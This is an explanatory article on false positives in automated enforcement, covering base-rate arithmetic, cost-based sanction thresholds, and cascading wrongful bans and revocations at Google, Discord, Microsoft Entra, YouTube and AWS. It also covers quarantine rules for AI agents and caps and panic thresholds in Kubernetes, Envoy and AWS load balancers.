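# Slow and appealable sanctions in automated enforcement: preventing cascades of false positives

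## What automated sanctions are and why they hit the innocent

An automated sanction is a restriction that a computer system imposes on an account, a credential, a machine or an AI agent because a detector flagged it. Social networks ban accounts this way, antivirus programs isolate files, and cloud providers switch off access keys, often before any person has looked at the case. Operators automate partly because of volume. Instagram and Facebook, for example, each have more than a billion monthly users. Operators also automate for speed, because a human reviewer would often get to a leaked access key too late to prevent abuse. Criminals run programs that search public code for leaked keys and abuse them quickly, for example to mine cryptocurrency, as Liu and Martucci (2024) of Google explained in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*.

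Some of these sanctions fall on people who did nothing wrong. A flag or sanction of that kind is a false positive.

On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. Google had banned him while he was trying to complete an identity check requested by Antigravity, its coding app. Many developers took this as proof that subscribing to Google's AI tools could make them lose access to their email. According to Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026), Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part", attributed it to systems that look for hijacked accounts, and restored the account within a day. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports Noah's explanation that the account had been inactive for some time before he activated a trial gift on it. A thief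 trying out a stolen account might do much the same.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are. Withdrawing one is called revocation. In March 2026 GitHub (2026), which hosts code, extended a service that lets anyone submit an exposed token they find, even a stranger's. The service revokes every valid token it receives, cuts off the access that came with it and emails the owner.

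Revocation can also start from a mistake. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is an administrator's account of being locked out of Microsoft Teams in April 2025 because Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, had listed his credentials as leaked. Microsoft told customers that it had wrongly logged some users' short-lived tokens and that, when it invalidated them as a precaution, it "inadvertently generated alerts" about compromised credentials. It had no indication that anyone had misused the tokens.

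The newest targets of automated sanctions are AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks and have their own access to files and services. Microsoft monitors agents in Entra for unfamiliar resource access, sudden spikes in sign-ins and repeated failed access attempts, and these detections help determine each agent's risk level. An administrator can set a policy that blocks risky agents from accessing resources or other agents, and Microsoft provides a template for blocking high-risk agents.

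### From signal to reversal

These systems restrict different things, but most of them follow the same sequence of steps.

Automated enforcement begins with a signal, an observable trace such as a sign-in from a new place or a burst of requests. The system combines signals into a score that should rise with the likelihood of abuse. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Useful inputs there include an account's age, how often it sends requests, how many other accounts share its internet address, and which sanctions it has already received. The system then compares the score with a threshold the operator has chosen and flags anything above it.

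After a flag, the system still has to decide what to do. This decision is a separate step because the same score can lead to very different treatment. Older systems decide by hand-written rules that combine the score with, say, a count of earlier strikes. The resulting action on a social network may be a warning, a puzzle that is hard for bots (a CAPTCHA), a temporary ban or permanent loss of the account.

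The last step is reversal, if the system allows it. The locked-out administrator cleared the risk by resetting his password. Google gave Noah his account back and said it would let more users restore access themselves with a code sent by text message. GitHub cannot reactivate a revoked token, so the owner has to create a new one and replace the old one wherever it was used. GitHub's service also has few intermediate steps. It calculates no score and checks only whether the submitted token is valid.

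### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can be right in most cases and still flag mostly innocent people. This can happen when the base rate, the share of guilty cases in the whole population, is low.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 of them are abusive, a base rate of 0.1%. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
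|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All accounts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are guilty, is 950 divided by 10,940 here, or about 8.7%. The detector flags more than ten innocent people for every abuser because its 1% error rate applies to a group 999 times as large as the abusive one.

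In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of guilty cases that the detector catches and f the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, then

precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The formula also shows that raising precision substantially requires lowering the false positive rate. A detector that caught every abuser, with the same 1% error on everyone else, would reach a precision of only 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold instead, to 0.1%, would lift precision to about 49%. To reach 90%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent account in 9,500. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes this argument about systems that detect break-ins to computer networks. Under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits their performance, and the rate they need may be unattainably low.

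Precision therefore depends on where an operator uses a detector as well as on how good it is. If a tenth of the accounts were abusive, as might happen among new sign-ups during an attack, about 91% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be abusive. An operator who measured precision during that attack and left the system running afterwards would overestimate how many of its later flags were correct.

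The arithmetic casts doubt on the claim in Microsoft's guidance on blocking risky agents that the impact on users is low because "legitimate agents are unaffected". That could be true only if the detector never flagged a legitimate agent. An agent given a new assignment will probably use resources outside its normal pattern, and unfamiliar access is one of the signals of risk.

Even a highly precise system makes many mistakes when it acts on a very large number of items. Meta's *False Positive Volume* distinguishes precision, which is a percentage, from false positive volume, which is the estimated count of harmless posts and other items that the company wrongly removed. If precision stays the same, more enforcement means more wrongful removals. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter. At a hypothetical precision of 99%, every hundred million removals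 would include a million mistakes. Wilson and colleagues similarly write that even the best known classifier makes "thousands to millions of mistakes" when it runs on every account or action in a large network.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in detecting hackers among ordinary users. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false alarms, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. In the example above, a flag raises the probability that an account is abusive from 0.1% to 8.7%. That is useful information, but it is a poor basis for a ban unless something further, such as a human reviewer, separates the guilty from the innocent.

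### How sure a system should be before it acts

How much certainty a sanction requires depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an account is guilty. Let F be how much worse it is to sanction an innocent account than to leave it alone, and let M be how much worse it is to leave a guilty account alone than to sanction it.

If the system sanctions, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Sanctioning is the better choice when

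(1 − p) × F < p × M

and rearranging gives

p > F / (F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong sanction is nine times as bad as a miss, p must exceed 0.9. In the example, p averages only 8.7% across the flagged accounts. Banning them all would prevent 950 units of abuse but do 9,990 × 9 = 89,910 units of harm to the innocent. The operator would have to raise the threshold until only the most suspicious accounts were flagged, which would let more abusers through.

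The rule can also justify acting on weak evidence. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a credit card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at $20, and forgoes a profit of 2% of the amount. Approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount and forgoes a $20 benefit from stopping the fraudster. For a payment of $100, F is then $22 and M is $120, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes about 15%. For $1,000, the threshold drops to about 4%. Refusing a payment that is most likely legitimate can make sense because the customer can usually pay some other way, while the bank cannot easily get its money back.

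A more severe sanction has a larger F, the harm done to an innocent user, so it requires a higher probability of abuse. Suppose that a miss does 100 units of harm, a permanent ban does 900 to an innocent user, and a request for a text-message code does 2. The ban requires a probability above 90%. The code request requires only about 2% if it stops abuse as well as a ban does, but it probably does not, since some abusers will pass the check. If it prevents only half the harm, M falls to 50 for that sanction and the threshold rises to just under 4%. The average flagged account in the example is still well above that threshold.

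Having a mild option also raises the threshold for the severe one. An operator who can request a code should compare a ban with that request. The ban does 898 more units of harm if the user is innocent and prevents 50 more units of abuse if the user is guilty. It is therefore justified only when p exceeds 898 / 948, or about 95%, compared with 90% when a ban is the only option.

Meta has tested on live platforms whether a wider choice of actions helps. Wilson and colleagues built a system that predicts how much abuse would follow each available action and how much the action would harm ordinary users, then picks the one with the best trade-off. They tested it against scraping, the bulk copying of user data by bots. Compared with hand-written rules applied to detector scores, it reduced scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no negative effect on the number of days people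 were active or the number of days they filed bug reports. Neither measure would have detected an innocent user who solved a needless puzzle and carried on the same day, so the result is better evidence about serious disruption than about irritation.

### Where the rule fails

The rule requires a probability, but scores often aren't probabilities. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the cases that receive a score of 0.9 really are guilty. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, using the cost-based threshold requires calibrated probabilities and plentiful, representative data. Elkan warned that naive Bayes classifiers, a common family, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. In such cases, he advised finding a working threshold by experiment.

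A shift in the base rate can do worse damage. Because real abuse is rare, developers often train detectors on data in which half the examples are abusive. Suppose such a detector gives an account a 0.95 probability of being abusive, and that this figure is correct for the training data. Elkan also derived the correction for a population with a different base rate, assuming that abusive and innocent accounts each look the same as they did in training. If only one account in a thousand is abusive, the corrected probability is about 0.019. A system that acted on the uncorrected score would ban people who are 98% likely to be innocent.

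Someone also has to decide what F and M are. Wilson and colleagues express the balance as a weight w, so that blocking one legitimate post counts as much as letting through w spam posts. Choosing w fixes the threshold, which is w / (w + 1) if spam is the only harm and the action stops all of it. But the business sets the budget for wrongly blocked posts, and it can readily measure only its own losses. A user who loses their email, their photos and the ability to reset their other passwords may lose far more than the company does by losing that user.

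Google Cloud ran into this disagreement over leaked keys. Since June 2024 it has disabled exposed keys by default, but customers can have it wait for signs of abuse, because Liu and Martucci recognised that disabling a key could disrupt a customer's working systems. The keys in these cases really have leaked, so customers can agree on p and still differ in how much an interruption would harm them.

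The rule also treats each case separately. Wilson and colleagues deliberately do the same, ignoring how a sanction on one account affects others because modelling every interaction would be impractical. This is reasonable when errors are scattered, but errors can share a cause, as they did when Microsoft's precaution set off false alerts in many organisations. An earlier sanction can also affect the score used to decide the next one.

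Operators can guard against errors that get past a threshold. They can cap the number of sanctions a system imposes at once, use reversible holds, and delay any increase in a penalty. They can also require a person to confirm the most severe sanctions, and let anyone sanctioned appeal to someone who can reverse the sanction.

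## How one wrong sanction becomes many

In a cascade, one wrong sanction causes others, so preventing the first would prevent the rest. For example, a system might ban one account by mistake and then ban everything connected to it. Correlated false positives are many wrong sanctions that share one cause, such as a faulty signature or a software bug, so preventing one doesn't prevent the others. If a bug bans 1,000 people separately, sparing one leaves 999 banned.

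To fix correlated errors, an operator has to find the shared cause, switch it off and reverse everything it produced. In a cascade, the operator can also stop the harm by preventing one sanction from leading to another, even without knowing why the first was wrong.

An average error rate does not show whether errors are correlated. Suppose a filter checks a million harmless images a day and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others. It will average 1,000 mistakes a day, with between 900 and 1,100 on nearly every day. A second filter makes no mistakes on 999 days out of 1,000 and flags all million images on the remaining day. It also averages 1,000 mistakes a day. A team of reviewers large enough for the first filter would be idle for years with the second and then face a thousand times the daily workload it was staffed for.

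### One faulty signal hits many accounts

Discord, a chat service, had a failure of this kind in 2026. Its systems compare uploaded images with known harmful material and flag those that look similar. This can catch cropped or altered copies, but it sometimes catches unrelated images too. Discord expected such errors, and according to the company's explanation, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), a member of staff reviews every flagged image, and the system is supposed to pause the user's uploads in the meantime.

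A bug made Discord's system ban accounts over harmless images, including chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventory screens, instead of taking the intended action. The same bug stopped the system from lifting bans automatically, so users remained banned even after a reviewer had cleared them. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one user claimed Discord had permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

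Discord's totals for the banned accounts differ by about 200. Its first post on the incident, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) reproduces, mentioned only around 200 accounts banned that weekend, 4 and 5 July. Later in the thread, the company reported around 8,200 accounts from May through the previous week, "plus the 200 more this past weekend", for a total of about 8,400. But Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, counted about 200 from the weekend and about 8,000 more since May, for a total of about 8,200. Vishnevskiy may have rounded the larger number, or the thread may have counted the weekend twice. The thread's wording supports 8,400, but the two statements are not enough to confirm either total.

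Vishnevskiy also linked the grids to only the 200 weekend bans and attributed the other 8,000 to "other benign images". The company's statement therefore doesn't support reports that Discord banned 8,000 people over grids.

The weekend's 200 bans, or 100 a day, were probably no worse than the weeks before. The 8,200 bans by 3 July average almost 130 a day if the bug began on 1 May, or about 240 a day if it began at the end of May. An alarm for sudden surges would have had little to detect. But many of the newest victims had posted the same recognisable kind of picture, so they could see that they had something in common.

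The total grew so large because bans accumulated. If reviewers had cleared each case within a day and the system had restored those users, only a day's worth of innocent people would have been restricted at any one time. Discord could have found the fault without better image matching, by searching for accounts that were still banned after a reviewer had cleared them.

The bug also made each matching error more harmful, because Discord's system imposed bans on evidence that the company had considered sufficient only for a pause in uploads.

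No Discord user lost an account because of another user's ban, so this was not a cascade. Fixing the bug prevented new bans, but the company still had to restore the accounts already banned. It announced that it had unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that users of the social network X added a community note disputing this. The same article says Discord has more than 200 million users a month, so the bug hit roughly one in 24,000, and a company that watched only the overall share of banned users could easily have missed it.

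### One protective action triggers another

In the Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025, Entra treated a precaution from another system as a sign of danger, which caused a second restriction.

The chain began with refresh tokens, which let an app keep a user signed in without asking for the password again. Microsoft normally records only descriptive data about these tokens. On Friday 18 April, it discovered that it had been logging some of the tokens themselves for a small percentage of users. Anyone who obtained those logs might have been able to use the tokens. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens.

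Office 365 for IT Pros found the next steps in the logs of one affected organisation. At 05:00:42 on Saturday 19 April, an internal Microsoft process added an app named MACE Credential Revocation to the organisation's directory. At 05:01 UTC, the app changed the date from which the administrator's refresh tokens counted as valid, forcing him to sign in again. Entra also issued the leaked-credentials alert that locked him out of Teams.

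Microsoft told customers that the false alerts went out between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, a day after the administrator's log recorded the revocation. The logged time of day fits that window, so Microsoft may have given the wrong date, or there may have been a second batch of alerts on Sunday.

The role of the MACE app is less clear. MACE, short for Microsoft Account Compromise Exchange, is a component that Entra uses to distribute notices about leaked credentials. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* describes it as newly deployed and blames it for flagging legitimate users. A Wancore report quotes an administrator who said that a Microsoft engineer had blamed the app's rollout, and adds that several people saw the app appear just before their alerts. Microsoft's statement to customers mentions the logging error and the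 invalidation but not the app. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* noted that customers were getting different explanations.

Both accounts could be true. The log shows the app changing the token date, so Microsoft may have used it to carry out the precaution. Because the app normally handles leaked credentials, anything it revoked might have produced a leak alert. But the public evidence does not establish whether Microsoft deployed the app for this purpose or happened to introduce it at the same time. Microsoft also did not say how many people lost access. The administrator found one affected account in his organisation, while others reported several.

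A calculation shows Entra's mistake. Suppose thieves hold the credentials of one account in 1,000, and a genuine leak alert is 1,000 times as likely for a stolen account as for a safe one. A genuine alert then raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to about 50%. But Microsoft applied its precaution to accounts because of a logging error, whether or not a thief had touched them. An alert caused by the precaution alone is equally likely for stolen and safe accounts, so the probability should stay at 0.1%.

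To avoid this error, a system has to record the reason for each action and pass that reason on. Entra's risk detection could then have disregarded a revocation that Microsoft had made as a precaution. Without the reason, a later system has only the fact that a credential was revoked, which often does indicate a real problem. Route flap damping, a method for suppressing unstable internet routes, has a similar weakness, because it can treat the series of updates that follows one change as repeated instability.

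The Entra incident was also a correlated failure, since one decision by Microsoft affected many organisations. Preventing the logging error would have removed the need for the precaution. Keeping the precaution from triggering alerts would have made it nearly harmless, because users would have had to sign in again but would have kept their access.

### Suspicion spreads along links

Some systems sanction one party because of its connection to another. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* states that a person whose channel the company has terminated may not use, own or create any other. The ban extends to the person's existing channels and to any channel that features them repeatedly or prominently. YouTube has good reason for this rule, since an owner who lost one channel could otherwise continue on a second.

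In November 2025, YouTube terminated a secondary channel belonging to Enderman, who makes videos about Windows and had more than 350,000 subscribers on his main channel. The notice linked the secondary channel to one with a Japanese name that had received at least three copyright strikes, which are upheld complaints that a channel used someone else's work. Enderman denied any connection with that channel. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the notice also warned that YouTube would remove Enderman's main channel unless it reinstated the linked channel, and the main channel soon disappeared.

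Other creators reported the same link. One of them, Scrachit Gaming (402,000 subscribers), named Enderman, 4096RED and "many others" in an appeal for help quoted in Sportskeeda's *Why was Enderman's YouTube channel removed?*. YouTube restored Scrachit Gaming the same day and contacted other affected creators, according to SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned*. Enderman also got his channels back.

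Enderman believed that AI had made the decision alone. SlashGear found it unclear whether a person had reviewed the ban. In a 13 November statement reported by PPC Land (2025), YouTube said it uses both automation and people to detect and terminate related channels. It said its staff had spent a week reviewing hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned, and had upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned a handful, and found no bugs or known issues.

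This review is weak evidence about whether the links are accurate. It covered terminations in general, and YouTube's examples of upheld decisions mostly involved spam, such as mass uploads of low-value or copied videos. YouTube could be right about most spammers and still have a serious fault in how it connects channels. When it links several creators to the same stranger and they all deny any connection, a shared error is more likely than a series of unrelated ones. But YouTube has not explained how the link arose.

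The volume of terminations also matters. YouTube deleted more than 12 million channels in 2025, according to *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers' livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* (Stewart, 2025). If one deletion in 1,000 were wrong, YouTube would have wrongly deleted more than 12,000 channels, yet it could correctly describe the vast majority of its decisions as sound.

Errors multiplied in both ways in Enderman's case. The link between the Japanese channel and several unrelated creators looks like a correlated error. The sanction then cascaded from Enderman's secondary channel to his main one. YouTube was right that he owned both, but the earlier mistake spread through that link to a much larger channel.

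A bad decision can also spread between accounts that really are linked. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes a creator with more than 100,000 subscribers whom YouTube banned over a comment the creator had written at age 13 on a different account. YouTube later apologised and called the ban a mistake.

Uncertainty builds up with each link, but a system that treats each earlier ban as proven ignores it. Suppose an operator is 90% sure that the first channel broke the rules, and each link has a 95% chance of being correct. If a wrong link always leads to an innocent owner and the errors are independent, the chance that the next channel belongs to an offender is 85.5% after one link, about 81% after two, and about 70% after five. An operator that requires 90% certainty for a ban should therefore not ban even the second channel without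 separate evidence against it.

Linking accounts can also make a wrong sanction harder to appeal. According to YouTube's notice, Enderman's main channel would survive only if YouTube reinstated another channel, which he said he had nothing to do with. An innocent person in that position needs a way to challenge the link itself, because they may know nothing about the case against the other channel.

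#### When AI agents depend on one another

Organisations that run several AI agents may deliberately let restrictions spread from one agent to another, because an agent can pass bad information to others. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a way for banks and other financial institutions to do this, using a map of which agents use which others' output. If an agent fails a test of its behaviour, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others, from running, even if those agents passed their own tests.

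In a simulation of 17 agents with 15 such dependencies, AG-01, which coordinates the execution of trades, was made to fail. Two agents used its output directly: a monitor of position limits and a calculator of exposure to trading partners. Three more agents depended on those two, and a sixth, which formatted reports, depended on one of the three. The system blocked all six and left the other ten running.

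Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that their rule always blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure. When the failure is real, this stops potentially corrupted data from spreading while unrelated agents keep working. But the rule does not account for how likely a failure is to be genuine, so a false alarm unnecessarily stops every downstream agent. In the example, one false alarm would take seven of the 17 agents out of service.

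How many other agents a false failure blocks depends on where it occurs. The four most critical agents supply the others, and a false failure in one of these four would block three to six others. Seven agents have nothing downstream, so a false failure in one of them would block no others. Averaged across all 17 positions, a false failure would block about 1.5 other agents.

The simulation did not test what would happen if AG-01 were healthy and flagged by mistake. Narayanan and Nagaraj also monitored whether each agent's written reasoning had drifted from an approved baseline, and the monitor perfectly separated the ten healthy agents from the other seven. But they had added artificial drift to those seven, AG-01 and its six dependents, and had used synthetic data instead of output from real language models. The result shows that the monitor can detect a large disturbance added to the agents.

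The design includes a defence against false alarms. When an agent's drift slightly exceeds the threshold, the system places it under review and lets the agents that depend on it continue. Only drift of more than one and a half times the threshold leads to immediate quarantine, which blocks those dependent agents. A quarantined agent must pass a full set of tests before it returns. For the most critical agents, the tests include attempts to manipulate the agent with hostile instructions.

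A time limit weakens this protection, because the system quarantines a critical agent if nobody resolves its review within two days. The intended threshold would place a healthy critical agent under review in about 5% of monitoring periods. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that a common but unsuitable way of setting the threshold raised this rate to roughly 90%. That method estimated normal variation by comparing two large samples, while the live monitor compared a large sample with a much smaller, noisier one.

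Suppose an institution made that error and its reviewers fell behind. All four critical agents could enter review for the same reason, and the system would quarantine them after two days. Together they supply every other agent except an indexer of logs and documents, which works alone. A single calibration mistake would then shut down 16 of the 17 agents. The correlated error would lead to a cascade because the overworked reviewers had not cleared the four critical agents in time.

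### Removal overloads the rest

Sanctions can spread even when no system treats one sanction as evidence for another. This happens when the restricted parties share work, as the servers behind a large website do. If a health check wrongly removes one server, the others have to take over its requests.

If the health check removes two of ten servers that are each running at 80% of capacity, the remaining eight must run at 100% to handle the same load. Even a small increase in demand then creates a queue that they cannot clear. They respond slowly or not at all, so the health check marks them as faulty too. If it removes one of them, the load on the other seven rises to 114% of their capacity.

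Trouble can start before the servers reach full capacity. In a standard model of a queue, with requests arriving at random and taking random amounts of time, the average response time is

response time = s / (1 − u)

where s is the average time needed to handle a request when there is no queue, and u is the share of capacity in use.

| Servers left | Load on each | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
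| 10 | 80% | 5 × s |
| 9 | 89% | 9 × s |
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 7 | 114% | Grows without limit |

A health check that rejects any server slower than 8 × s would accept all ten servers at first. After one wrong removal, the remaining nine would average 9 × s, and the check could reject them all.

A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, because the later servers really are slow and the health check measures that correctly. It then removes each one as if it were defective, but the servers are slow because they are overloaded, so each removal reduces capacity and makes the overload worse. Restoring the first server would reduce the load on the others.

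Spare capacity determines how many wrong removals a group of servers can absorb. With N servers at load u, the remaining servers reach full capacity after N × (1 − u) removals. For ten servers, that means two removals at 80% load and five at 50%. Running at a lower load costs more in normal times. Another defence is a cap on removals, which keeps a minimum number of servers in service even when they look unhealthy.

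A group of AI agents could fail in the same way. If an operator quarantines some of the agents sharing a task queue, the others will take on more work and sign in to more services. Microsoft's agent monitoring treats a spike in sign-ins as a sign of risk, so the extra work could make innocent agents look suspicious.

### How large a cascade becomes

The size of a cascade depends on how many further mistakes each mistake causes. Let R be the average number of wrong sanctions that one wrong sanction directly brings about. The first one causes R others on average, those cause R × R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

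1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R = 0.5, each original mistake leads to one more on average, for an expected total of 2. With R = 0.9, the expected total is 10. If a shared fault initially produced 1,000 wrong sanctions, the final number would be about 2,000 with R = 0.5 and 10,000 with R = 0.9.

The formula also implies that lowering R helps most when R is high. Reducing R from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the expected total from 10 to 5, the same effect as halving the number of original mistakes. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the total only from 1.25 to about 1.11. An operator with a high R should therefore first weaken the links between sanctions, while one whose sanctions rarely cause others will gain more by improving the detector. One proposed method for AI tools weakens these links by reducing suspicion at each step as it spreads from tool to tool.

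When R = 1, each round of mistakes is, on average, as large as the last. If the number of further mistakes varies at random, a cascade will eventually die out, but a few become so large that the expected total is infinite. When R is above 1, the rounds tend to grow. With R = 1.5, the tenth round after the original mistake contains about 58 wrong sanctions on average, and the total by then is about 171. A real cascade stops when it runs out of targets or someone intervenes.

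Even when R is above 1, many cascades end early by chance. If the number of further mistakes that each mistake causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of random events, about 42% of cascades with R = 1.5 die out on their own. An operator who has seen a few small incidents therefore can't conclude that the next will also be small.

Real systems rarely have one fixed R. In the simulation with 17 agents, the original failure blocked two agents, which led to three more, which led to only one. The cascade then ended because no other agents lay downstream. Among overloaded servers, R can rise instead. The first removal may cause no others, but once the spare capacity is gone, the next can bring down all the remaining servers. Measuring R while the servers had plenty of capacity would not reveal this risk.

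To estimate R, an operator has to record which earlier sanctions contributed to each new one. When it reverses a mistaken sanction, it can then count the later sanctions that the mistake contributed to and reconsider them. That count would have been zero for Discord's bans, despite the thousands of victims. It would have been at least one for the termination of Enderman's secondary channel, which led to the termination of his main channel.

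## Limiting how many are sanctioned and how severely

When one fault causes many wrong sanctions, the total harm is roughly

number of innocent parties sanctioned × harm to each per day × number of days

An operator can limit how many people are sanctioned, how severely, and for how long before anyone knows what went wrong. Suppose a fault would lock 20,000 innocent people out of their accounts for five days. A cap of 1,000 lockouts would cut the harm by 95%. Replacing the lockout with a restriction that is a tenth as harmful per day and ends after one day would cut it by 98%, and using both limits would cut it by 99.9%.

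### A surge in flags is evidence against the detector

Suppose a detector usually flags 200 accounts a day, 90% of them abusive, and one morning it flags 20,000. The operator's records suggest that a bug causes a flood of this size about once in 500 days, while a real attack does so about once in 2,000. The probability that this flood comes from a bug is

(1/500) / (1/500 + 1/2,000) = 80%

If the bug flags only innocent accounts and the attack only abusive ones, each flagged account now has about a 20% chance of being abusive. Its detector score may be the same as it would have been the day before, when 90% of flags were correct.

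The result depends on how often real attacks cause surges this large. If they did so once every 100 days, the probability of a bug would be only about 17%. An operator therefore needs a record of past surges and their causes, which a new service won't have.

### Caps and panic thresholds in use

Software that manages groups of servers removes those that seem to have failed. It already limits how many it removes at once, because wrongly removing too many can bring down the whole service.

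Kubernetes runs programs on a cluster of machines called nodes. When a node stops reporting, Kubernetes marks it as unreachable, waits five minutes and then starts evicting the node's programs so that they can run elsewhere. The default limits, given in *Nodes* in the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, normally allow evictions from at most one node every ten seconds. Once 55% of the nodes in a zone (a separate part of the provider's infrastructure) look unhealthy, Kubernetes slows to one node every 100 seconds, or stops evicting if the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer.

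The rule changes again when every node in a zone looks unhealthy. If this happens in only one zone, Kubernetes continues evictions at the normal rate, because operators use several zones so that work can move when one fails. If it happens in every zone, Kubernetes treats the problem as a fault in its own connection to the nodes and evicts nothing.

Take a cluster of 300 nodes in three equal zones, and suppose that a faulty check marks working nodes as unhealthy.

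| Nodes wrongly marked | Eviction rate | Nodes evicted in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in one zone | 1 every 10 seconds | 50 |
| 60 in one zone | 1 every 100 seconds | 6 |
| All 100 in one zone | 1 every 10 seconds | 60 |
| All 300 | None | 0 |

The smallest of these errors, which affects 50 of the 100 nodes, does more damage than a slightly larger one because it falls below the limit's threshold. The limit also delays recovery when the failures are real. If the 60 nodes had truly died, the last of their programs would wait 100 minutes to move instead of ten.

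Slowing evictions only gives people time to step in. If nobody did, Kubernetes would still eventually evict all 60 working nodes. A limit on the total gives firmer protection. Envoy, a program that distributes requests among servers, has such a limit. By default, it ejects a server after five server errors in a row, but Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* caps ejections at 10% of the group by default. If 60 of 100 servers wrongly looked faulty, Envoy would eject ten of them and keep using the other 50.

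One of Envoy's tests also gives some protection against shared errors, because it compares servers with one another. By default, a server fails the test if its success rate is more than 1.9 standard deviations below the group's average. If nine of ten servers succeed on 99% of requests and the tenth on 60%, the cut-off is about 73%, and the tenth fails. If three of the ten succeed on only 60%, the average falls and the spread widens, which lowers the cut-off to about 53%, so none of them fails. This helps if a shared measurement fault caused the low figures, but if the three servers really are broken, the test misses them.

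Envoy's *Panic threshold* describes a second limit, which is needed because other health checks can still mark servers as unavailable. When fewer than 50% of the servers are available, Envoy ignores their health status and sends requests to all of them. This keeps the few remaining servers from failing under the full load.

A panic threshold works only if most servers normally look healthy. Lazovskiy (2023), in *All cluster endpoints are active despite health checks*, asked why Envoy kept sending traffic to database servers that failed health checks. One server was the master and the others were standbys, which were meant to fail the checks. Another user, Stephan Zuercher, suggested that Envoy was in permanent panic mode because fewer than half the servers ever passed, and advised setting the threshold to 0.

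Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sets a much lower threshold by default. Its application load balancer checks each server every 30 seconds and removes any that fails two checks in a row, according to AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups*. If every server fails, the balancer "fails open", meaning it sends traffic to all of them anyway. AWS's domain-name service has the same last resort because an application may be able to serve users even while it fails its health checks, according to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems*.

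Waiting until every server has failed can be too late. If nine of ten servers fail their checks, the default sends all traffic to the tenth. If each server had been running at 80% of capacity, the tenth would receive eight times the traffic it could handle. Customers can raise the threshold. In an example from AWS's *Using load balancer target group health thresholds to improve availability*, a group of ten servers with a minimum of five healthy ones fails open once six fail.

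### What happened without a cap

An AWS outage in October 2025 shows what can happen when a system has no limit on partial removals. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that its network load balancers began checking new servers before those servers' network settings had fully spread. Healthy equipment failed some checks and passed others, so the system repeatedly removed it and put it back. This extra work slowed the health-check system, which then triggered automatic failover, removing a whole zone's capacity from a load balancer. Some applications had too little capacity left, and their users got connection errors.

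AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Engineers switched off automatic failover at 9:36 AM, which returned the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. AWS is now adding a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove during an automatic failover. This cap would have limited the damage during the almost three hours people needed to find and apply the fix.

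Another safeguard failed during the same outage. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system didn't respond. The system did respond, but with invalid data, and the site blocked legitimate customers from their support cases for almost three hours. A rule that fails open only when a detector doesn't respond gives no protection when the detector returns wrong results.

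### Adapting caps to accounts

A cap based on the share of all users would do little on a large social network. Discord's bug affected roughly one user in 24,000, far below any percentage cap that would make sense for servers. An account system should instead compare the number of sanctions with the usual number.

An operator that normally bans 200 accounts a day might stop automatic bans after 600. In the flood of 20,000 flags, the system would ban 600 accounts and leave 19,400 for another response. This limit would prevent 97% of the wrongful bans if a bug caused the flood, but would let 97% of the abusive accounts escape an immediate ban if an attack caused it.

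A separate cap for each detection rule would catch faults too small to exceed the overall limit. If a rule that normally bans five accounts a day bans 100, its own total rises twentyfold, but the overall total rises only to about 295, well within the limit of 600.

A daily cap would probably have missed Discord's bug, because the wrongful bans built up over about two months. A limit on how many accounts can be restricted at once could have caught it. Envoy's 10% ceiling is this kind of limit, while Kubernetes limits only the rate.

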